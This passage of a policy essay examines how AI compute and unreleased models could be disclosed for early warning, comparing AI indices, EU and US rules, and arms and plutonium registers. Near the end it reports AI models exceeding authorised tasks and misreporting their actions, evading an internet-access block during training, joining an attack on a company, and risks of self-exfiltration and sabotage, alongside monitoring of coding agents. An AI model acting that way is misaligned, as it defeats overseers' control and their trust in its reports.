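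Finally, people may misread silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran experiments in which one player knew a number and could either reveal it truthfully to a second player or say nothing. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the second players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Such feedback is rare for compute, because outsiders seldom learn how many chips a silent developer had. An index helps by giving silence no points, whatever its readers would have assumed.

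### The reasons for secrecy about compute

Competition is the most obvious reason to keep compute figures secret, and Google's version of the argument has some merit. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so anyone who knows two of a model's compute, size and amount of training data can estimate the third. For example, a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a model with 100 billion active parameters implies about 10 trillion tokens. Only five of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed how much data they had used, so a FLOP figure could reveal a data total that a developer has chosen to hide.

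However, this argument is about the compute used for one model. A developer's total stock of chips serves research, customers and many models, so a competitor can't infer from it how any one model was made. Rivals could still learn from the total how much the developer could train, and suppliers could learn how urgently it needs more chips, so developers would have some reason to object. Rounding the figure, as suggested earlier, would reduce the harm.

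Some companies have disclosed a good deal about their compute without obvious damage. DeepSeek disclosed the hardware and duration of the final training run for a model that drew worldwide attention. IBM and Writer are weaker examples because they don't compete to build the largest models. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed their shares, which suggests that developers will release such figures when they want something in return.

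Google also argues that exact numbers could help attackers reverse-engineer a model and find its weaknesses. This security objection would be serious for a list of data centres with their locations and defences, but it is much weaker for a national or company-wide total. Google and Anthropic have both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the index point for it, and that information seems at least as sensitive as a rounded number of chips.

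Fear of litigation gives developers another reason to withhold compute figures. Bommasani and colleagues note that these figures relate to environmental impact and so could expose a company to legal liability. Copyright claims are a more expensive risk. Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion, and a FLOP figure may help a plaintiff estimate how much text a developer used. But the figure can't show which books that text included, and a court can order the company to produce much better evidence. Here too, a developer's total stock of chips reveals less than the compute used for a single run.

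Some developers withhold a figure because they don't have it. In 2024 a few told the Stanford team that they depended on their compute suppliers for energy data. That is a fair reason to leave out energy figures. But a company that rents compute knows roughly how much it rents, so it has a poor excuse for withholding chip figures.

### Voluntary reporting to the OECD

Governments have tried a friendlier form of disclosure than a public ranking. The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for these organisations to report how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. Its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* calls this a "common, voluntary structure".

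The first batch of reports came from 19 organisations, according to OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the first round produced 25 reports in all. That is more than Stanford's seven, but the OECD framework is open to many more organisations and doesn't rank them, so taking part risks less embarrassment. In 2026 the OECD introduced a simpler version, partly to attract small and medium-sized firms. OECD (2026) invites participants to update their reports every year but does not require them to.

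OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists areas such as risk management, risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. The main problem for early warning is that a developer could describe all of these practices at length without revealing how many chips it has. More reports from small firms would help spread good practice, but few of those firms could carry out a training run that would warrant a warning.

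### What the law requires, and who sees the answers

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring some developers to report compute. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that a model will reach it. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold, because they allocate compute in advance. A notification can therefore arrive during training, much earlier than any entry in the Stanford index.

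Article 53 of the Act also requires developers to draw up technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this must include the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Developers must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

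Very little of this reaches the public. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it has to protect trade secrets, and the Act does not require it to include the FLOP figures. Article 78 also requires the authorities to protect confidential information. Companies that build products on a model receive separate documents, but Annex XII does not require these to state training compute. The public does get a summary of the training data, which may help with copyright questions but not with estimating how many chips a developer has.

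The Act's main advantage over an index is that the Commission can fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Wan and colleagues, the duties took effect in August 2025 and the penalties a year later. But the duties concern models that a developer places on the EU market. They also cover compute for each model rather than the developer's total stock, so a company with 5 million chips could send much the same notification as one with 10,000.

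An accompanying code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply, encourages them to consider publishing some of their documentation. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index have signed all of it, and xAI has signed part. There is little evidence yet that the code makes developers more open about compute. Excluding IBM and Writer, the signatories averaged 0.5 of the nine compute points, while the companies that didn't sign averaged 1.8. The code came out too late to have had much influence on these scores, so the comparison shows only that companies willing to sign aren't necessarily open about compute.

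The United States briefly had a rule that came closer to what early warning needs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would also have to report its location and total computing power. The order set the initial threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, which is about 100,000 H100s at the speed assumed earlier.

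The cluster rule applied to each data centre separately, so a company with 90,000 chips at each of 20 sites would have had no cluster to report, despite holding 1.8 million chips in total. Still, the rule covered hardware directly, and the rule on training covered plans as well as finished models. Companies would have reported to the federal government, and the order gave the public no right to see the reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting them every quarter, but it had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

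| Arrangement | Information about compute | When it arrives | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford index | Compute for one flagship model, if the company agrees | Once a year | Everyone |
| Hiroshima framework | Mainly practices, with no general count of chips | Yearly updates by invitation | Everyone |
| EU notification | That a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks | The Commission, while the public gets a list of models |
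| EU documentation | Training compute, training time and energy | On request | The AI Office and national authorities |
| US order, revoked in 2025 | Training runs above 10^26 operations and large clusters | Quarterly, under the proposed rule | The federal government |

The arrangements that produce the most useful information keep it from the public. Bommasani and colleagues note that their index counts only public disclosures, and they suggest that future versions could also assess what companies tell governments or clients. An early-warning index could do this without publishing any secret figure by awarding a point to a developer that publicly confirms it has notified the Commission of every model covered by the duty. The Commission would know if the statement conflicted with its own records, so lying about this would be riskier for a developer than giving the Stanford team a false number.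 However, the Commission could not detect a run that the developer had also hidden from it.

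## Getting declarations from states

A government can pass a law to find out about compute at home, but no treaty obliges it to tell other governments what it finds, so for now any declaration would be voluntary. Diplomats have decades of experience with voluntary declarations about weapons. These are one kind of confidence-building measure, a step states take to make their conduct more predictable to one another. Other examples are setting up a hotline and inviting a rival to watch a military exercise.

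### Proposals for AI

OpenAI and a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on which of these measures would suit AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) lists the participants' ideas, none of which involves declaring compute: crisis hotlines, incident reports, documents describing a model's abilities and limits, labels for AI-generated content, joint attempts to make a model misbehave, simulated crises, and shared datasets and tests.

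One likely reason is that compute is sensitive. Shoker and colleagues observe that states dislike agreements that reveal too much about their capabilities, but can cooperate on safety without helping a rival build better models. A chip count reveals something about capability, so it is harder to ask for. Like a developer, a state might also have reasons to make its compute look smaller or larger than it is.

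States can agree on confidence-building measures more easily than on treaties, because they can start with a few partners, change the terms as they go and withdraw with few consequences. Easy withdrawal is a drawback for early warning, because a state may then leave for a trivial reason.

Some later proposals would make declarations compulsory. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty. The treaty would require states to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about two standard servers) into declared facilities that others could monitor. This requirement goes far beyond what any government with a large stock of chips has offered.

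Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps states can close once they have the political will. The strongest systems for checking nuclear agreements all grew out of weaker ones. Baker also thinks states could overcome their reluctance to disclose where their data centres are. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons.

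A public index of voluntary declarations would be a weak first early-warning system. Four older registers give some idea of which states would take part and what it would mean if one stopped declaring.

### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly set up this register in 1991, soon after Iraq had bought a large arsenal abroad and invaded Kuwait. Its aims include preventing a "destabilizing accumulation of arms", according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments. UNODA, the UN disarmament office that runs the register, calls the information a possible "early warning mechanism". An early-warning index for compute would have a very similar purpose.

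Every year the UN asks its members to report their imports and exports of seven types of major weapon, from battle tanks to missiles. They may also report how many weapons they hold and how many they bought from their own industry, but the UN does not press them to.

More than 120 countries reported on their arms trade in 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *2001 UN Register of Conventional Arms*. Participation then fell sharply. SIPRI counted no more than 48 reports on exports or imports in any year from 2014, and only 39 for 2020. Participation has since partly recovered, in part because states can now have their Arms Trade Treaty reports count for the register too. UNODA received 69 reports in 2024, from 36% of UN members.

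The collapse in reporting gives little cause for alarm. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* links it to the disappearance of "nil returns", which are reports from countries that had no imports or exports to declare. The largest exporters went on reporting fairly consistently, and UNODA estimates that the register still captures about 90% of the global arms trade by volume. States without a large compute cluster would probably stop reporting too, so they should be able to confirm that they have none in a single line.

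China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States was listing its own arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed in 2007. In the meantime China bought many Russian aircraft and ships, but outsiders could still follow much of this trade because Russia kept reporting its exports. A similar dispute could easily arise over compute, since Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI chips and any register of chip exports would need an entry for it.

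The Russian reports show the register's main strength. Every transfer has a seller and a buyer, so one country's report can reveal what the other's leaves out. If the countries that export AI chips declared their sales, outsiders could estimate the stock of an importer that declared nothing. The estimate would miss smuggled chips and those that a country makes and uses at home, as China increasingly does.

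The register has the same gap for weapons. Of the 69 states that reported in 2024, only 15 gave their military holdings and only five gave their purchases from domestic industry. SIPRI records the argument that states making their own weapons should be as open as those that import them. Mensah and Holtom's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* reports that every expert group reviewing the register since 1994 has considered giving domestic purchases more weight, but the only change any of them recommended was an optional form in 2022. A compute register that began by covering trade and left the reporting of stocks optional would probably stay that way for decades.

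The UN also collects reports on military spending, but four of the five biggest spenders in 2022, including the United States, China and Russia, did not report, according to SIPRI. The United States publishes its defence budget in great detail, so its failure to report hides little. An index should therefore give a state credit for what it publishes anywhere, not only for what it files with the register.

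### Civil plutonium and China's halt

In 1997 nine countries with civil nuclear industries, including China, France, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States, agreed to publish their stocks of civil plutonium every year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulates the declarations as document INFCIRC/549. They are the closest precedent for declarations of compute, because they cover what a state holds rather than what it buys or sells. The countries are asked to round most figures to the nearest 100 kilograms, which is also a precedent for rounding figures in compute declarations.

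China declared that it held 40.9 kilograms of separated plutonium at the end of 2016, then stopped making declarations. Separated plutonium has been extracted from used reactor fuel, which makes it usable in weapons. China's declared stock was enough for about five bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb of 8 kilograms each. China was building a larger extraction plant at the time, and in late 2017 it began work on a reactor that could produce more plutonium. It gave no clear public reason for stopping its declarations.

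In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found hundreds of missile silos under construction in northern and western China. The US Defense Department's estimate of Chinese warheads rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. Someone who had treated China's missing declaration as a warning would have been alerted about three years before researchers found the silos.

However, the halt may have had little to do with the warheads. Independent estimates put China's older military stock at almost 3 tonnes of plutonium. At about 4 kilograms per warhead, 600 warheads need 2.4 tonnes, so China could have built them all without any civil plutonium. The declarations never covered the military stock, so China could have kept filing them throughout the build-up. The halt may have more to do with China's plans for its new reactors.

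Japan continued to declare its plutonium, but its figures for 2011 and 2012 omitted 640 kilograms in fuel that an operator had loaded into a reactor that was shut down and stayed shut. Officials treated the fuel as being in use, although it had never been used, and outsiders noticed the omission in 2014. Declarations of AI chips could similarly omit chips that a company has received but not yet switched on. A declaration should specify whether it includes chips in storage, because a state could otherwise leave out a large stock without breaking any rule.

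### Returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They later added vaccine plants, defence programmes and past weapons programmes. Participation has risen from 17 states in 1987 to a record 113 in 2024, or about 60% of members, according to the UN's *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). Some members publish their declarations, while others share them only with fellow members.

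A missing declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention has rarely meant much, because many of the states that don't file are small, with few laboratories and few officials to fill in the forms. The worst failure was the Soviet Union, which filed from the start while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia admitted to the programme in its 1992 declaration, after the Soviet Union broke up. An index that awarded points for filing would have given the Soviet Union a good score.

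The convention has no inspectorate, so nobody could have caught the omission by checking the returns on site. Shoker and colleagues nevertheless list the convention among treaties with third-party verification.

### The TOP500 list of supercomputers

TOP500 is the only one of these registers that covers computing. Twice a year since 1993, its organisers have listed the 500 fastest supercomputers among those whose owners or makers submit a result on a standard test. Governments fund many of the machines and can discourage their laboratories from taking part, although they are not formally responsible for submissions.

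China had 228 machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in November 2019, more than any other country, but only 47 in June 2025. The important change was that its best new machines stopped appearing. The fall in the total overstates the loss of disclosure, because many of the 2019 entries were near-identical commercial clusters that hardware makers had submitted, and old machines drop off the list as faster ones arrive.

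In November 2021 Chinese researchers won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for work on a new Sunway machine that nobody had submitted to the TOP500 list of the fastest computers. The trade press reported that China already had two machines capable of a billion billion operations per second. No listed machine reached that speed until the American Frontier in mid-2022, so the world's fastest computer was probably missing from the list for some months.

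American sanctions probably caused the lapse in China's reporting to TOP500. The United States restricted exports to several Chinese supercomputer organisations in 2019 and to seven more in April 2021. Jack Dongarra, a founder of TOP500, has suggested that China keeps quiet to avoid further restrictions. If so, the lapse did hide real capacity, but China may have been building the machines anyway and only stopped reporting them. An index with an obvious link to export controls would give states the same reason not to report.

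TOP500 also misses much American compute. Elon Musk's company xAI has never submitted Colossus, one of the largest AI clusters, and most other big commercial clusters are missing too. Running the test required for listing takes a cluster away from paying work, and its owner gains little from being listed. The test also measures high-precision arithmetic, which matters for simulating weather or nuclear explosions but much less for training AI models. A country could therefore have few entries, or slow ones, and still have a large amount of AI compute.

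### The Transparency Barometer

These registers collect declarations but do not score them. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, has scored countries that export pistols, rifles and other small arms since 2004. Its Transparency Barometer relies largely on information from states, including national reports on arms exports, submissions to the UN register and customs statistics. It gives each country up to 25 points across seven headings, most of which have a rough equivalent for compute.

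| Heading | Points | Possible equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | 1.5 | Are the figures recent? |
| Access and consistency | 2 | Does the state publish them regularly, where anyone can find them? |
| Clarity | 5 | Do they separate types of chip and types of owner? |
| Comprehensiveness | 6.5 | Do they cover government, private and military hardware? |
| Deliveries | 4 | How many chips arrived, and from where? |
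| Licences granted | 4 | Which chip exports did the state approve? |
| Licences refused | 2 | Which did it block? |

The barometer's best feature is how it chooses which countries to score. It covers every country that appears to have exported at least $10 million of small arms in a single year since 2001. Importing countries' customs records can reveal who these exporters are, so a secretive exporter can't avoid being scored by declining to take part. Iran and North Korea have received zero points in several editions, while Switzerland has often come first. A compute index could likewise score every state that independent estimates credit with more than, say, 50,000 H100-equivalents. A country that disclosed nothing would then be left out if it had a few hundred chips, but would score zero if it had a million.

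The barometer has two weaknesses that matter more for early warning than for its own purpose. The Small Arms Survey scores what states report without checking its accuracy, so a state can earn points for false figures. The barometer's scores also tend to describe trade from two or more years earlier. This delay is tolerable for rifles, which remain in use for decades, but a two-year-old count of AI chips could miss most of a country's stock.

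### What a state would have to count

A government knows about the public clusters it pays for, so these are the easiest to declare, but they are a small part of the total in countries where companies own most of the hardware. To count private clusters, a government needs the legal power to require figures from companies, and few governments have used such powers for chips.

The European Union already collects some of the data it would need. Since 2024, its energy efficiency rules have required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and other details to a European database. That would power roughly 400 H100s and their servers, so almost any cluster that matters would exceed the threshold. Officials would still have to ask how much of the equipment consists of AI chips. Only combined figures are public, but these would be enough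 for a national total.

Declarations of military compute are harder to get. The plutonium declarations leave out military stocks, and a compute declaration that did the same would give states an obvious place to hide chips. Governments will not list their military clusters one by one, but they might include them in a national total without showing them separately. Even this total would not capture all military compute, because armed forces also rent it. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The hardware used for such contracts may serve military and commercial customers at different times, so a declaration of chips can't give a clear military figure. A state could declare how much commercial compute its armed forces bought in a year, but this would be much more sensitive than the national total.

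The most difficult cases are data centres that belong to a company from one country, stand in another and serve customers in a third. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that the United States and the United Arab Emirates have agreed on plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, five gigawatts would power around 3.5 million H100s, or some 70% of Google's estimated stock, so the campus is too large for an index to leave out.

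Suppose an American company owns 500,000 chips there and rents them to a developer in India. Three countries could claim them or disown them:

| Rule | Who declares the chips | What the rule captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | United Arab Emirates | Hardware that a government could inspect, cut off or seize | Control by an owner or customer abroad |
| Ownership | United States | Everything that a country's companies have worldwide | Foreign companies' hardware at home |
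| Use | India | Who can train a model now | Chips standing idle, and customers who change from month to month |

Declarations based on use are the most relevant to a hidden training run, but states would struggle to make them. The Indian government, for example, may not know what computing power a private company rents abroad, and the American owner will probably regard its customer list as confidential. Location is the most practical main rule, because buildings don't move and a government can inspect those on its own soil.

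A state should also declare the foreign-owned chips on its soil and the chips its own companies own abroad. States already use the plutonium form to report the total in the country and, in separate notes, how much of it belongs to foreign bodies and how much the state holds elsewhere. Without the second note, Japan's holdings would look much smaller than they are, since about four-fifths of its roughly 45 tonnes are in Britain and France.

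For example, a state might have 1 million chips on its soil, 100,000 of them foreign-owned, while its companies and government own another 300,000 abroad. It would declare all three figures, and readers could work out that its companies and government own 1.2 million chips in total. If every state used the same form, readers could also add up the totals by location without counting any data centre twice.

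The extra figures would also allow a check like the one used in the arms trade. If the Emirates declared 500,000 American-owned chips and the United States declared 350,000 in the Emirates, one of the two would be wrong, and journalists or rival governments could ask about the difference of 150,000. The check only works if both states declare and use the same date and the same rule for converting chips into H100-equivalents.

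### What the CNAS index leaves out

The CNAS tracker of state-backed AI projects is the closest thing to a country-by-country record of government compute, but it leaves out the United States and China because its main purpose is to follow other countries' efforts. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) says later versions may add them. According to CNAS, 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in these two countries, so the tracker can't warn of a build-up where one is most likely.

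The CNAS tracker might warn of a surprise elsewhere. CNAS plans to update it every quarter, whereas most indices come out yearly or less often. It also includes projects with undisclosed budgets if there is good evidence of government money and substantial scale, so that secretive countries aren't left out. CNAS had found 185 projects by June 2026, and governments announced more new infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. A sudden jump in one country's projects would probably show up within months if its government announced them.

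American data centres abroad can still go uncounted. CNAS counts a foreign company's project only if the host government, or a body it controls, is a partner, investor or funder. If Microsoft built a purely commercial data centre in Malaysia, CNAS would not list it under Malaysia, whose government would have no stake in it, or under the United States, which CNAS does not cover. That makes sense in a record of national ambitions, but an early-warning index would have to include the data centre somewhere.

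CNAS also excludes any project for which it has few sources, relies mainly on press reports or lacks important details, and it doesn't publish its grades for certainty. The exclusions keep the tracker reliable, but readers who want early warning may want to know about a partly documented cluster. An early-warning index could list such projects separately and mark them as unconfirmed.

The share of projects in CNAS's tracker with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026. Governments may be relying less on foreign technology, or they may be naming fewer of their suppliers. Without fuller disclosure, the figures can't show which explanation is right, but the second would matter more for a transparency index.

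### The dialogue between the United States and China

Any register of compute would be of limited use without the United States and China, which have most of it and have only just begun to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

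Neither government appears to have announced an exchange of data on compute. An incident channel is much closer to the hotlines and incident reports on the 2023 workshop's list than to such an exchange. It could help after an AI system has attacked a network or malfunctioned, but neither side would learn from it how many chips the other has. It also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, the Chinese military refused to take a hotline call from the American defence secretary, as Shoker and colleagues recount.

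The dialogue could lead to an exchange of figures, but the nuclear precedent suggests this may take years. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting nuclear weapons in 1969. Their first agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence, as Baker notes, and the Soviet negotiators used American figures for Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union did not formally provide its own totals until the 1979 treaty. The United States and China could move faster if each started by declaring one rounded figure for the compute on its territory, which the other already estimates.

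## Counting models that have not been released

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. The cluster that trained it may fill several buildings, but the file needs no power in storage. Its owner can copy it in hours, alter it or delete it without anyone outside noticing. This makes a declaration of models much harder to check than a declaration of chips.

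Theft adds a further problem. Because a thief takes only a copy, the developer's declaration stays correct while the thief's holdings grow.

Outsiders have the best chance of noticing a model while its developer is training it or after it goes on sale, because training a model and serving it to customers both take a lot of chips. Between those two stages, a small team can run the model on a few of the many thousands of servers a large developer owns.

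### What to count as one model

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that training can resume after a fault. The developer then makes different versions by fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. It may also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days, using just over 10^26 FLOP, and saves a checkpoint every day. It fine-tunes the last checkpoint into three versions: one for chat, one for programming, and one that refuses nothing, for its safety testers. It distils the chat version into a small model with a tenth of the compute. It then loads the chat version onto 1,000 servers.

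| What counts as a model | Total |
|---|---|
| Every copy, stored or running | 1,104 |
| Every distinct file | 104 |
| Every finished version, including the last checkpoint | 5 |
| Every finished version above 10^26 FLOP | 4 |
| Every original training run above 10^26 FLOP | 1 |

The fourth rule is close to California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which adds the compute for any later fine-tuning to the compute for the original run. A fine-tune that costs a few hundred dollars can therefore produce another model above the threshold, while the distilled model stays below it even if it is nearly as capable. New York's RAISE Act originally also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to a client alert on Mondaq. The final version adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law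 After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That change could have lowered a developer's total even if the developer held the same models.

For early warning, the last rule is the best starting point because the developer can't change the total by saving more files. But it misses improvements made after the original run, which can be large. OpenAI has shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra but will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. A count of original runs would show no change in OpenAI's holdings, however much those later versions improved.

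A declaration should therefore list each original run once, and under it any version that is much more capable or has had its safeguards removed. At present, developers decide for themselves what "much more capable" means. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it regards Gemini 3 Pro as its last "new" flagship under its safety framework, although it released Gemini 3.1 Pro afterwards. New York will let each developer set out how it decides when a model has changed enough to need fresh disclosure, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. An index would need one rule for all developers, such as a fixed gain on a named test.

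### What outsiders learned in 2026, and when

Several models became known in 2026 before the public could use them.

| Model | Earliest known internal use | When outsiders learned of it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February | 26 March | A leak, then an announcement on 7 April |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | By 1 August | About 1 August | A post about mathematics |
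| Unnamed mathematics model (OpenAI) | No date reported | September | Claims about solved problems |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | No date reported | 28 September | News that OpenAI had shelved it |

Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest dates. Anthropic's system card, the document describing the model and its tests, says that staff could use an early version from 24 February. Fortune reported on the model on 26 March, after Anthropic had left a draft announcement where outsiders could find it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix security holes. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser. Without the leak, the companies that maintain this software would have learned of the model six weeks after its first internal use,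 unless Anthropic told them privately.

The leak shows that a developer doesn't fully control when outsiders learn of a model. But outsiders learned of this one by luck, and they know the start date only because Anthropic later chose to publish it.

The mathematics model is almost the reverse, because OpenAI has published a lot about its results and little about the model. In September the company said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that later that month the company said an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts and estimated that the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.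 International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, whose name it has not disclosed.

None of this shows how large the model is or when training began. If the month of training ran up to the September announcement, outsiders learned of the model within weeks, which is quick compared with any existing index. If OpenAI held the results back, the gap was longer. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that scientists can't use. If developers agreed, outsiders would lose one of their few sources of information about unreleased models, unless the developers opened the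 models to scientists instead.

The public appears to have first learned of GPT-6.1 Astra on the day OpenAI said it had shelved the model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI had planned to release it in October but found that it sometimes exceeded its authorised tasks and did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI deserves some credit for saying so. If a developer shelves a model without announcing it, outsiders have no product launch from which to infer that the model exists.

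### How many unreleased models OpenAI has

Outsiders can't reliably turn such announcements into a count. In February OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described proofs by "an internal model". In May OpenAI (2026) credited a result in geometry to "an OpenAI model". In early August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited further results to an internal version of Astra. A "pre-release model" had taken part in the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Gizmodo asked OpenAI how that model was related to the one it was about to launch and received no reply.

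By the end of September OpenAI had at least two unreleased models. One was GPT-6.1 Astra, and another got around a block on internet access on 20 September, while it was in training. OpenAI said these were different models, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The mathematics model could be either of them or a third. If they all come from the same base model, counting original training runs would give one. The count has no known upper limit, because OpenAI may have models it has never mentioned.

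A declaration could clear up much of this confusion by giving each original run a permanent code. OpenAI could then say that "model 14" had solved the mathematics problems and "model 15" had caused the September incident, without revealing a product name or how it made either model.

### What companies say about internal use

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked three questions about internal deployment:

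- Did outside safety tests come before or after broad internal deployment, meaning that many teams had access for normal use?
- How much safety testing does the company require before such use?
- Which safeguards does it require, such as keeping logs or restricting access to versions that refuse nothing?

None of the survey questions covered how many models a company was using internally or for how long. Five of the nine companies responded. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Companies could skip questions, and the institute published their answers.

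On the first question, OpenAI said its outside tests finished after broad internal deployment, while Meta said its own finished before. Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests of this kind. Anthropic and Google did not specify the order. OpenAI's answer is useful for early warning because it confirms that many of the company's teams were using a flagship model before outside testers had finished, though it doesn't show how long before.

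On the second question, Z.ai said that it has formal rules for internal use but that they are less strict than those for release. OpenAI, answering in its own words, said that a model with strong hacking skills might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research, so the company needs to prepare more carefully for internal use. It also described a system that reviews everything its internal coding agents do and alerts the company to suspicious actions.

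Z.ai gave the fullest list of safeguards, including analysing all internal use for abnormal activity and keeping logs for at least 30 days. Logs could help establish when staff first used a model, but 30 days is too short for checking a quarterly declaration, because a company that kept only the minimum would have no logs from the first two months of the quarter.

### What the law requires

California goes further than most places because SB 53 covers models the public can't use. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing or storing a model. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

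This is the closest existing duty to a quarterly declaration of unreleased models, but it has three gaps. The summary has to cover risks rather than list models, so a developer could write about "our internal systems" without saying how many there are. The developer can also choose a longer, reasonable interval. Finally, lawmakers took assessments of internal models out of the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, according to the official digest, available from Plural Policy.

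SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, and giving it to testers doesn't count. Anthropic could therefore have let its staff use Mythos for six months instead of six weeks without having to publish this report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A developer must publish a framework that covers how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Because the framework describes procedures, it would not show how many unreleased models the developer has. As in California, the assessments of internal use are exempt from public records law. From 2028 a state office will publish a yearly report with anonymised information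 about safety incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

Reports of individual incidents to the New York office must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The office may therefore learn about an unreleased model after something has gone wrong with it, which limits the usefulness of these reports as early warnings.

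China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities, who had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. That figure counts services rather than models, and a Chinese developer could use a model internally for years without filing anything. The EU's notification duty has a similar limit because it is tied to the European market.

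### Three indicators and their weaknesses

**The number of unreleased models above a compute threshold** is the obvious item to declare, but the item suggested earlier for developers covers only finished models. "Finished" is a poor test because the mathematics model was apparently solving open problems while still in training, and a developer can always say that it plans to train a model further. Broad internal use is a better test, because a company can't easily claim that a model is unfinished when hundreds of its staff rely on it. The declaration should include any model in broad internal use, as well as any that has finished training.

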